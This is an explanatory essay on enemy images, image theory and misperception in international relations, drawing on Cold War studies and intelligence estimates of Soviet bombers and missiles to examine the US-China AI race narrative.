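# Enemy images and the AI race between rival states

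## What is an enemy image, and what is an AI race narrative?

At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments on AI policy, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "hostile foreign adversaries" were turning AI into a weapon. He said authoritarian regimes were using it to "strengthen their military, intelligence, and surveillance capabilities", and that European allies should be wary of "partnering with such regimes". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that criticizes this framing of AI policy, treats the speech as a clear statement of the American security case.

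The warning claims that other states mean harm, that they are acquiring the means to do it, and that nobody should do business with them. When such beliefs last, political psychologists call them an enemy image, meaning a stable belief that another state is hostile in its aims, comparable in power and untrustworthy. This belief shapes how the people who hold it read new evidence about that state. One speech cannot show that a speaker holds an enemy image, since politicians also say these things for effect. The concern here is what happens when a government does hold one.

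Scholars developed the idea of the enemy image during the Cold War to understand how Americans and Soviets saw each other. It matters for AI because the United States and China are now the two leading AI powers, and people in government and industry often describe AI development as a contest between them. A mistaken image of the other side as hostile could push both countries to build dangerous technology too fast and pass up agreements that would benefit both, but a government that ignored an accurate one could suffer a permanent loss.

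### Where the idea came from

The economist Kenneth Boulding made national images a subject of study in their own right. His *National Images and International Systems* (1959) starts from a mathematical model by Lewis Richardson, in which the speed at which one nation grows more hostile depends on how hostile the other already is. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the hostility of nations A and B, the model is $dh_A/dt = f(h_B)$ and $dh_B/dt = g(h_A)$. Boulding objected that A's leaders cannot observe $h_B$. They respond to what they believe it to be, so A's image of B's hostility should replace $h_B$ in the first equation, and likewise for B in the second. "It is always the image, not the truth, that immediately determines behavior," Boulding wrote. With this change, two nations that start with no ill will toward each other can become enemies if each begins by believing the other hostile.

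Strictly speaking, people rather than nations hold images of an enemy. Boulding distinguished the small group who decide on war and treaties from ordinary citizens, and thought that in long-established nations the two groups mostly share one "folk image", which children pick up in the family. Other writers put more weight on deliberate cultivation. *Enemy Images and Conflict* (Yilmaz, 2005) surveys arguments that politicians keep an enemy in view to justify military budgets or distract from trouble at home. The difference matters for AI because a folk image of China might take a generation to shift, while an image that a few hundred officials and executives sustain could change when those people or their incentives do. Boulding thought imposed images were fragile compared with inherited ones. But even widely shared images can change quickly. Boulding pointed out that within fifteen or twenty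 years Americans had gone from seeing Germany and Japan as enemies to seeing them as valued allies, and from seeing Russia as a wartime ally to seeing it as the great enemy.

*The belief system and national images* (1962), by the political scientist Ole Holsti, applies the idea to one person, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s. It treats an image of another state as one part of a person's belief system, meaning that person's complete view of the world. Holsti, Boulding and the psychologist Ralph K. White, who wrote on misperception in the Vietnam War, later contributed to *Image and Reality in World Politics*, an issue of the *Journal of International Affairs*.

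### Image theory and its types

Most of the concepts in this research came from one relationship, an obvious weakness by the 1990s. In *Beyond the enemy image and spiral model*, Herrmann and Fischerkeller (1995) objected that psychological studies had relied too heavily on notions peculiar to the Cold War. They kept the enemy image and added four other ideal types, each of which should lead to its own set of strategic behaviours. Researchers call the result image theory.

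The types come from three judgments that an observer makes about another state. The first is whether the other state threatens the observer's country, offers it something to exploit, or has goals compatible with its own. The second is how powerful the other state is compared with the observer's country. The third is relative cultural standing, or how advanced or sophisticated the other society looks to the observer. Certain judgments tend to occur together.

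| Image | Goals of the other state | Its relative power | Its relative cultural standing | Policy the image tends to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Threatening | About equal | About equal | Containment and deterrence |
| Ally | Compatible | About equal | About equal | Cooperation, often through shared institutions |
| Imperialist | Threatening; it wants to dominate | Stronger | Higher | Resistance, usually short of open conflict |
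| Colony | Open to exploitation | Weaker | Lower | Intervention and control |
| Degenerate | Open to exploitation | Equal or stronger | Lower, and in decline | Pressing for gains at its expense |

Later researchers added a "barbarian" image, for a state that seems threatening and strong but culturally inferior.

An enemy image requires a rival seen as roughly equal in strength, so an American official who thinks Chinese laboratories can only copy does not hold a full enemy image, even if the official's language is harsh. Officials in Beijing and Washington may also hold different kinds of images of each other. A Chinese official who sees the United States as a stronger power bent on holding China down has an imperialist image, and can be expected to favor resistance and self-reliance more than head-on competition.

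Herrmann and Fischerkeller applied the theory to relations across the Persian Gulf from 1977 to 1990 and found that it helped to explain otherwise puzzling behaviour. Herrmann, Voss and colleagues (1997), in *Images in International Relations*, tested four of the types in experiments. Three of the four formed coherent units, even for inexperienced analysts, and with the enemy image, feelings and beliefs together predicted which policy people chose. The last column of the table is therefore better supported in its first row than in the rows below.

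### What an enemy image is not

An enemy image is different from a threat estimate, though people often confuse the two. A threat estimate is a judgment about what another state can do and is likely to do, with a date or a probability attached. For example, an analyst might estimate that a Chinese laboratory will match a certain American model within six months, and after six months everyone can check whether that was right. An enemy image has no such date. It influences how the analyst interprets the evidence for an estimate, such as whether a delay means that the laboratory is struggling or that it is hiding something. Two analysts with opposite images can arrive at the same estimate, and one analyst can revise an estimate every month for years while keeping the same image.

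A rivalry of interests is also different from an enemy image. Boulding distinguished "real" incompatibility, where one nation's hopes for the future rule out the other's, from "illusory" incompatibility, where some arrangement would satisfy both but mutual suspicion keeps them from reaching it. Two states that claim the same territory have a real incompatibility even if their leaders like each other. Boulding cautioned that even real incompatibilities depend on what people want, which can change. They are therefore not fixed, though they are harder to treat than illusory ones. The United States and China have some of both. They cannot both be first in AI, so their clash is real if each wants to be first, but neither would gain from an AI that escaped everyone's control.

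People's sense of rivalry may not closely match their interests or their images of the other side. Reinhard, Gianiodis and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived rivalry in intergroup conflict*, report an October 2019 survey of 307 Jewish Israelis about Iran. Those who saw Iran as a rival also tended to score high on an enemy-image scale, but the correlation was only 0.42. When the researchers controlled for political outlook, perceived threat and several other attitudes, felt rivalry still predicted support for escalation, as did choosing the label "enemy" for Iran, but the enemy-image scale did not. The scale was fairly unreliable in this sample, which may partly explain that result, and this is one survey about one pair of countries. Still, it is a reason not to attribute every hostile policy to an enemy image.

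Securitization, a term from security studies, is the presentation of an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. An enemy image is a belief about a state, and securitization can happen without one, as when a government securitizes a pandemic. In AI, the two reinforce each other. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed the academic and policy literature and concluded that securitization largely drives the "AI cold war" framing, because officials and commentators see AI's military uses as vital to national security and to ideological competition. The main complaint in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is that accepting this view turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival.

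An enemy image can be accurate. Yilmaz defines it as a stereotyped and dehumanized picture and describes the images that rivals form as "distorted", which seems to build error into the concept, but also concedes that enemy images sometimes rest on experience, as with Nazi Germany. A definition that includes distortion would assume that any enemy images China and the United States hold of each other are inaccurate, when that is what we want to find out. It is better to define an enemy image by its stability and its effect on how people read evidence, and then to ask separately whether it is accurate. Even an accurate enemy image has a drawback, because the people who hold it may be slow to notice when the other state changes.

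### The AI race narrative and its strong form

The AI race narrative describes AI development as a contest between states that one of them must win. It is older than the current generation of AI systems. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), citing 2018 work by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, separated the risks of the narrative from the risks of an actual race, and observed that constant comparison between China, the United States and Europe had made the fear of falling behind a main motive for AI research. Separating the narrative from the race is useful because governments can talk of a race that only one of them is running, and companies can race without any government mentioning it.

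In its weaker form, the narrative is about markets, military strength and prestige. Leads matter but are temporary, so a state that falls behind can try again. In the strong form, the losers get no second chance, because the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on every rival. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came close to the strong form in 2024 when it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

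*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lays out the reasoning behind the strong form roughly as follows.

1. AGI could do the work of AI researchers, so AI systems would help to build better AI systems.
2. Each improvement would speed up the next, and AI might pass quickly from AGI to superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability.
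3. A state that got there first, even by a modest margin, could then pull far ahead of the rest.
4. It could use the lead to find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence that nothing gets through, and so neutralize the nuclear weapons that now keep the great powers from attacking one another.

There are objections at nearly every step. Sceptics of rapid change argue that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect. Others think any lead would be short-lived because rivals' spies would steal the results. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Accepting any one of these objections leaves only the weak form, in which coming second is unpleasant but survivable.

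One can accept the strong form's premises and still reject its advice. Rendall and colleagues think a decisive advantage is possible, but they argue against racing for it because at most one side can win and it might not be the United States, the race itself could set off a war, and hurried developers could lose control of the AI. The narrative's claim that "the first to arrive could dominate" leads to "we must arrive first" only with a further belief about what the rival would do with the advantage and whether it would ever agree to hold back. The enemy image supplies that belief, which makes racing seem like the only option.

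People disagree about how far the narrative describes anything real. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes one critic who calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. The critic argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that hardly anyone outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) places the real race to AGI among competing companies, most of which have their headquarters in the United States.

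### The security dilemma, and two models of conflict

An arms race can also start without hostile images, and without anyone wanting a war. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for the situation in which steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. One government strengthens its defences. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the new forces are for defence or attack, so it strengthens its own, which gives the first government more reason to worry than it had at the start. Robert Jervis, who did the most to develop the idea, argued that the dilemma is worst when defensive and offensive weapons look alike and when attackers have the advantage.

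AI fits both conditions well. The same model can find flaws in software to repair them or to break in. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so each side must guess what the other has. They also note that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them to invent biological weapons.

Jervis also described two models of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, conflict comes from mutual fear between states that would settle for security, so reassurance helps and threats make matters worse. In the deterrence model, it comes from an aggressor who sees concessions as weakness, so reassurance encourages further demands and firmness is the better response. The usual examples are Europe before 1914 for the spiral model and Hitler's Germany in the 1930s for the deterrence model.

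The two models can imply opposite policies, as with American limits on selling advanced chips to China. If the spiral model fits, the limits confirm Chinese fears and spur a larger Chinese effort, but if the deterrence model fits, lifting them gives an aggressor the means to do harm and teaches it that pressure works. A government with an enemy image has in effect already chosen the deterrence model for that rival, often without noticing it had a choice. It may have chosen correctly. An official who starts from the spiral model can be just as wrong, and against a real aggressor that mistake could do more harm.

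Some theorists doubt that images matter much in either case. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer hold that no government can be sure of another's intentions, so great powers compete for advantage whatever their leaders think of each other. If so, softening the American image of China, or the Chinese image of America, would change little beyond the tone of the contest. Herrmann and Fischerkeller reply that theories of the international system as a whole cannot explain why particular states adopt the policies they do. All governments face this uncertainty, yet Washington treats Chinese AI laboratories differently from British ones, and power alone does not obviously explain the difference.

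### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States leads in AI at the end of 2026. Its companies offer the strongest public models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. The American government talks openly of winning, and China has for years aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. It is less clear that the two are in the same race, since Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Other countries also have a stake in the outcome, and He and Heeks urge scholars to look beyond the two rivals to third countries, including those of the Global South. So far, most of the evidence on hostile images and AI concerns the United States and China.

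## How does an enemy image change the way evidence is read?

Suppose a leading AI laboratory in a rival country publishes research on how to keep advanced AI systems under human control. Two officials could interpret the paper differently without either making an obvious mistake. One takes it as a sign that the rival worries about the technology and might agree to limits. The other thinks the rival wants to look responsible while it races ahead in secret.

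Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information about other states into the theories and images they already hold. He expected this tendency to be strongest when the evidence is ambiguous and when people are confident in their image. Evidence about a rival's AI is often very ambiguous, because outsiders cannot see most of what a laboratory is training or holding back.

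### Noticing, explaining and remembering

An image affects what people notice. In an experiment that Jervis cites, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman asked people to identify playing cards, some with the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognize these cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they had identified one odd card correctly, they spotted others much faster. By the same logic, an official who does not expect cooperation from a rival needs clearer evidence to recognize it than to recognize hostility. The effect can also hide danger. British and French leaders in the 1930s knew that a state could have unlimited ambitions, but they did not think Hitler's Germany had them.

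People explain a rival's behaviour differently from their own. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross) describes how people in general put other people's actions down to character more than they do their own, and think others are more prone to bias. Richter (1992) describes the same habit in both Cold War governments. Each attributed its own hard line to circumstances and the other's to an aggressive nature that responded only to strength.

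In a 1961 article on Soviet-American relations, the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner described American schoolchildren looking at photographs of Russian roads lined with young trees. When their teacher asked why the Russians had planted the trees, one child said they hid what was going on behind them, and another said planting them made work for prisoners. When asked about trees along American roads, the children talked about shade and dust.

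In 1960 Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, travelled in the Soviet Union and talked to the people he met. Their picture of the United States was very close to the American picture of the Soviet Union. Each side thought that the other's government was the aggressor, that it exploited and deceived its own people, that most of those people did not really support it, and that nobody could trust it. Bronfenbrenner called these matching hostile views a mirror image. One traveller's conversations cannot show how common the Soviet view was, especially since people there had reason to be careful with a visiting American. One side's accusations may also be more accurate than the other's. But the match means that an official's strong conviction about a rival is poor evidence that the conviction is true, since an official on the other side may be just as convinced of the reverse.

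*Ingroup Biases and the U.S.-Soviet Conflict* (1989) reports similar evidence from a questionnaire given to adults at an American community college. Respondents interpreted the two governments' actions in ways that protected a good opinion of the United States and a bad one of the Soviet Union. Those with different perceptions of the Soviets also interpreted Soviet actions differently. This is a correlation, so the image may have shaped the interpretation, or people may have formed the image by watching what the Soviet government did.

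Memory filters the evidence further. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), draws on psychological research which found that people remember information better when it is concrete and emotionally involving. Such information then influences later judgments more than drier material that may be more reliable. Years afterwards, people will probably remember a spy scandal better than a long period of quiet compliance with a technical agreement. Friendly events can be vivid too, and two leaders may long remember a warm meeting.

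Evidence against an enemy image tends to arrive in pieces. Jervis proposed that people can keep a belief more easily when contradictory information comes bit by bit than when it comes all at once, because each item is small enough to overlook, dismiss or treat as an exception. If a rival publishes a safety paper in March and admits a few foreign researchers in October, officials may explain away each event when it happens. They would find this harder if the rival announced both steps together, along with several others.

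Jervis did not think this behaviour was necessarily irrational. Scientists also explain away awkward results, and they would make no progress if they gave up a well-supported theory at every anomaly. But the habit can lead to mistakes. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande saw that a star seemed to have moved, dismissed this as unreasonable, and so missed the chance to discover Neptune. People who turn out to be right are not necessarily more open-minded. Winston Churchill fitted each ambiguous Nazi action into his existing beliefs just as Neville Chamberlain did, but Churchill's beliefs were correct. Still, Jervis thought that decision-makers more often err by holding on to an established view for too long than by giving it up too easily.

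### Dulles and the bad-faith model

The best-known study of such a belief is Holsti's study of John Foster Dulles. Holsti collected the judgments about the Soviet Union in Dulles's public statements as secretary of state, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. He scored how hostile they made Soviet policy seem, and how strong, how successful and how good or bad overall they made the country seem. Then he compared the scores from one period to the next.

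Dulles's general opinion of the Soviet Union barely improved when he saw its hostility decline. The correlation between his opinion and the hostility he perceived was close to zero, which suggests that his opinion depended little on Soviet conduct. When he thought the Soviets were behaving better, he also tended to think that they were weaker and that their policies were failing.

This combination made the belief very hard to change. Hostile Soviet acts confirmed it. Dulles took milder acts as signs that the Soviet Union was in trouble and had no choice, and that American pressure was therefore working and should continue. When Moscow announced a large cut in its army in 1956, he commented that he would rather have the soldiers on guard duty than making atomic bombs. Scholars call this the bad-faith model, in which even conciliatory acts count as evidence of weakness or deceit.

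*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* finds a related pattern in three cases: the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death, Soviet disarmament efforts, and brinkmanship, or pushing a crisis to the edge of war. In public, Dulles tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on things outside his control. People who defend a policy this way count its successes as evidence for it but never count its failures as evidence against it.

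The Dulles case may overstate the effect of an enemy image. He was speaking to Congress, allies and voters, and may have sounded firmer in public than he was in private. He may also have been partly right, since states in difficulty do sometimes make concessions that they mean to take back later. Ullrich found in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* that President Eisenhower and Dulles took until 1956 to change their perceptions of the Soviet Union, which had been changing since Stalin's death in 1953. So the image delayed the change by about three years but did not prevent it. In AI, though, an American image of Chinese laboratories that was three years out of date would miss several generations of models, and it could be just as wrong about what the Chinese government wants.

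### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to see exactly where suspicion enters. Let $H$ mean that the rival is hostile, $B$ that it is benign, and $E$ that it publishes safety research. The observer's belief after the publication is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid B)\,P(B)}$$

Say that the observer starts out 80% sure that the rival is hostile. The observer also thinks that a hostile state would publish such research 20% of the time and a benign one 60% of the time. Then

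$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.16}{0.28} \approx 57\%$$

That is a large change from one publication. Now suppose that the observer thinks a hostile state would publish safety research 55% of the time, as a trick to make competitors relax. Nothing else changes, but the answer does:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.55 \times 0.8}{0.55 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.44}{0.56} \approx 79\%$$

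Both calculations start from the same belief and differ only in how likely the observer thinks a hostile state is to publish. If the publications are independent, a suspicious observer who uses the 55% figure would need to see about thirteen of them to lower their belief in hostility as much as a single publication does for the observer who uses 20%.

Silence matters as well. If the rival publishes nothing, the observer can apply the same formula to that.

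| Assumed chance that a hostile state publishes | Belief in hostility if the rival publishes | Belief in hostility if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 89% |
| 55% | 79% | 82% |

An observer who expects hostile states to publish as a trick learns little from a publication, and must also learn little from silence. In each row, the two possible updated beliefs average to the original 80% when weighted by how likely the observer thinks each outcome is, so if one outcome would raise the belief, the other must lower it.

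### When is the suspicious reading reasonable?

Suspicion of a rival's moves is often reasonable. Jervis pointed out that it is logical to be suspicious of a state's moves if you believe the state is aggressive, and that anyone who estimates intentions has to allow for deception. Publishing a safety paper also takes few resources. In the usual theory of signals, as Yarhi-Milo sets it out, observers learn nothing about a state's intentions from an act that a state with bad intentions could do as easily as one with good intentions. A costly signal is an act that a hostile state would be unlikely to take, for instance because it uses up resources that the state cannot get back or severely limits what it can do later.

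A careful sceptic might therefore be open to evidence but give little weight to a paper and a lot to, say, a decision to let foreign inspectors into the country's largest data centres. Suppose the sceptic thinks a hostile state would do this 5% of the time and a benign one 30% of the time, since even benign states dislike inspections. The decision would then lower the sceptic's estimate of the chance that the state is hostile from 80% to 40%.

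Suspicious people also notice things that others miss. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, several Soviet ships carrying missiles had unusually large hatches and rode high in the water, which meant that their cargo was bulky but light. Jervis thought that only an analyst trying to show that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice these signs.

The reasoning becomes circular when the observer chooses the numbers to protect the conclusion, for example by counting the same suspicion twice. The 55% figure is meant to estimate how often the rival would publish safety research if it were hostile. An observer who raises it from 20% to 55% because the rival is *probably* hostile has made this mistake, since the 80% starting belief already includes that suspicion. A good reason to raise the estimate would be separate evidence about how hostile states use safety research, such as a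 record of governments publishing it as cover for secret programmes.

An official might also switch rows in the table, dismissing published safety research as a trick, which leaves belief at 79%, but treating silence as damning, which raises it to 89%. Each reaction seems sensible alone, but together they allow the official's belief to rise by nine points and fall by only one, so over time it will tend to rise whatever the rival does. Dulles did something close to this with Soviet hostility and Soviet weakness, although he did not put numbers on it.

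As a safeguard, Jervis suggested deciding in advance what evidence would count for and against one's theory. An official who believes that a rival in the AI race is acting in bad faith could write down now which acts would change that belief, and by roughly how much. If the official cannot think of any, nothing the rival does can correct the belief. The official should also worry if the rival does one of the listed acts and the official then dismisses it as a trick.

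Jervis also thought people should be suspicious when all their opinions support the same policy without being logically connected. In the debate over banning nuclear tests, supporters tended to believe that fallout was very harmful, that further tests would yield few technical improvements, and that a ban would help peace. Opponents tended to disagree on all three, though the harm from fallout has nothing to do with how much engineers can learn from a test. In the AI debate, whether China is racing, whether inspectors could check an agreement, and how likely advanced AI is to escape human control are also separate questions. Someone whose answers all favour the same policy may have reached some of them because it is more comfortable when they don't conflict.

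### How people respond to signals in experiments

Experiments show that costly signals do not work as simply as the theory suggests. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed opinion further apart.

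This result is hard to reconcile with the view that people are all good Bayesians who differ only in their starting beliefs. With the numbers from the first calculation, someone who is 80% sure that a rival is hostile should move by about 23 points, and someone who is 20% sure should move by only about 12. In the Iran experiments, the people with more reason to update were less likely to do so. This does not prove that they were irrational, because survey answers are not exact probabilities and wary respondents may have had reasons to expect Iran to cheat. Yarhi-Milo describes a cleaner test, which is whether people with the same starting beliefs and the same uncertainty respond in the same way to the same costly signal. Still, if the result carries over to AI, a real Chinese concession might mainly convince Americans who were already relaxed about China, without changing the minds of those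 who were alarmed.

Part of the explanation may be that the beliefs and feelings in an enemy image are connected. If they are, as Herrmann and colleagues found for most of the images they tested, someone who learns that a state is threatening will probably infer the rest of the image. If one belief is then corrected, the others can lead them back to it. Because feelings are also involved, a briefing that corrects a factual error may not change what people want to do.

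In 1999, Michele Alexander, Marilynn Brewer and Herrmann studied how images form. They gave people descriptions of relations between countries, varying whether the countries' goals were compatible and how they compared in power and status. The images people formed largely matched the ones image theory predicts. This is encouraging because it suggests that images depend on perceived relationships and would change if the relationships did. But the participants were forming new images in a laboratory, which is much easier than giving up an image one has defended for ten years.

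### Do leaders and committees do any better?

Most of these subjects were students or members of the public, who don't decide on export controls or arms agreements. Experienced officials may read evidence more carefully. In a 2022 analysis, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared political elites with ordinary citizens across 162 pairs of experimental treatments. He found that political scientists had overstated the differences in how the two groups make decisions. Where the groups' political attitudes did differ, it was often because elites are a different mix of people, rather than because they have special expertise.

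In a study published in 2018, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon tested costly signals on members of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. The signals affected how these politicians judged an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm, which supports the standard theory. However, the politicians differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals, and the differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. The study was about resolve, and politicians might judge friendly gestures differently.

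Advisers may not catch a leader's mistakes. Three large experiments that Kertzer and others published in 2022 found that groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish choices, such as thinking less of a proposal because a rival made it. Whether one person led the group or its members were equals made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as badly as uniform ones. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and others, found that groups begin with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals do and revise it less when they receive new information, so first impressions may count for more in a committee than any later signal.

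Tyler Jost, Kertzer and others studied 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents became more likely to choose conflict as hawks came to dominate the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views. Time pressure may also make conflict more likely. In four studies, including an experiment that hurried people's answers, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer found that intuitive thinking favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while slower thinking leans toward diplomacy. A government that believes it has only months to respond to a rival's AI would have less time for slower thinking.

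The strongest evidence on how real governments judge their adversaries is Yarhi-Milo's archival work. She read more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials, covering British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. She compared three accounts of how observers judge an adversary's long-term intentions. They might look at costly behaviour, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding international organization. They might look at military capabilities, above all large changes in them. Or they might attend to evidence selectively, depending on their own expectations and where they work.

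The cases fitted selective attention best. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Leaders who took office with more hawkish views were less likely to find reassuring acts credible, and explained them as deception or as the result of economic or domestic pressures. Intelligence services relied mainly on evidence about the adversary's weapons, because they had spent years learning to count them.

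If the pattern holds for AI, an intelligence agency that tracks chips and data centres will tend to infer China's intentions from them, while a president who has just had a good summit will infer them from the summit. They could disagree sharply, and neither would necessarily know more about what Beijing intends. An agency may also have a stake in the answer. Jervis noted that the CIA stood to lose its special place in government if Americans decided that espionage and subversion were no longer vital to their security, so it was no surprise that it interpreted events in a way that stressed the need for them. A government office set up to counter Chinese AI would have a similar reason to keep seeing a threat.

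Yarhi-Milo's cases show that governments are selective about the evidence they use. She chose not to ask whether the leaders and analysts were right, because that would have required establishing what Soviet and Nazi leaders intended. A leader who uses evidence selectively can still reach the right answer, as Churchill did.

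## What did Cold War governments get wrong and right about each other?

Historians now know fairly precisely how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union built during the Cold War, and can compare those numbers with American forecasts. The intentions of leaders on either side are much harder to establish.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s American intelligence agencies feared that the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States in long-range bombers. From 1955 to 1957 they projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff, reports that the Soviets never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers to refuel other aircraft in flight. In 1954 the agencies had expected as many as 850 tankers by 1959, but the Soviets acquired only about 70. Analysts knew little about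 Soviet aircraft production, so they estimated what Soviet planners would need, using much the same reasoning as American planners. The "bomber gap" caused a public outcry, but by 1958 the CIA had deflated the idea, partly with photographs of Soviet aircraft plants taken by U-2 spy planes.

American agencies at first expected Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December the agencies forecast 100 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. They had lowered these numbers by February 1960, when they issued a joint estimate that the U.S. State Department later published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*.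 Air Force intelligence dissented and gave its own figures.

| Date | Joint American estimate of Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Air Force estimate | Actual Soviet number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1964 | At least 350 | 880 | 209 |

The actual number for 1960 comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the later numbers come from Garthoff. The joint estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high.

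American stations monitored Soviet test launches closely, so analysts had a good idea of what the missile could do. But they had very little evidence about how many the Soviets were making or where they were deploying them. In an internal history, the CIA (1970) acknowledged that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers at all, but American defence planners needed some. The analysts also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. This was fair, since they could not see most of the Soviet Union, but it meant their forecasts depended mostly on what they assumed about Soviet ambitions.

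Those assumptions also affected how analysts read the evidence they did have. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long time. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought their missile had problems. The Air Force thought it worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it rapidly. The Air Force was wrong, because Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of their bulky first model and wait for a better one.

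The Air Force, which would operate most of any new American missiles, benefited from the high estimates of Soviet missiles, as did the Democrats who wanted to succeed President Eisenhower. John F. Kennedy said on television in October 1960 that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association cautions that it is hard to be sure of anyone's motives, and Kennedy was relying on official estimates. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the overestimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles was not so important, as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

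American satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap in 1961. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the new photographs and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, contradicted expectations so sharply that the estimates did not change at once. In June, American intelligence agencies were still forecasting up to 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1964. In September they estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers in service, which was still too high.

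The United States kept building missiles after the missile gap had vanished. According to Weapons and Warfare, Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, said in 1967 that the Soviets had few missiles when he took office but could have built many more. Because Washington was unsure what they intended, it produced Minuteman and Polaris missiles as insurance. Between 1963 and 1967 the United States added 1,060 strategic missiles and bombers. The gap probably made the build-up easier to justify, but it may not have been the main cause, since the first American ICBM entered service in 1959 and the build-up outlasted the gap.

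### When the forecasts were too low

By the 1970s many critics of American defence policy believed that Washington always overestimated the Soviet threat, built too many weapons in response, and so drove the arms race. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) tested whether Washington did overestimate the threat. He collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the defence secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1972, and compared the 51 he could check with what the Soviets had deployed by mid-1972.

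Most forecasts of Soviet forces gave a range. The low end was never above the real number, the middle was above it twice, and the high end was above it only nine times. For ICBMs, the middle of the range was on average two-thirds of the real number. That average understates the error, because the totals included missiles that were already in place or that analysts knew the Soviets were building. Counting only the additions analysts had to predict, Wohlstetter found that the Soviets added three times as many ICBMs and twice as many submarine missiles as the middle forecasts implied.

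Garthoff disagreed with the hawks of the 1970s about almost everything else, but the figures he gives from the intelligence agencies' estimates show the same error.

| Date of American estimate | Year forecast | Forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

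The 1964 forecast was at least 671 launchers too low. That was a larger error than in the notorious December 1957 forecast, which was about 500 too high.

Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed American officials in the 1960s from overestimating Soviet missile forces to underestimating them. Officials also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would do. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted to deter an attack and had decided it needed more than 1,000. The officials' image of Soviet missile plans was not especially hostile, but it still led them to dismiss evidence. When the Soviets paused construction, perhaps because of bad weather or because a better missile was on the way, some officials concluded that the build-up was levelling off.

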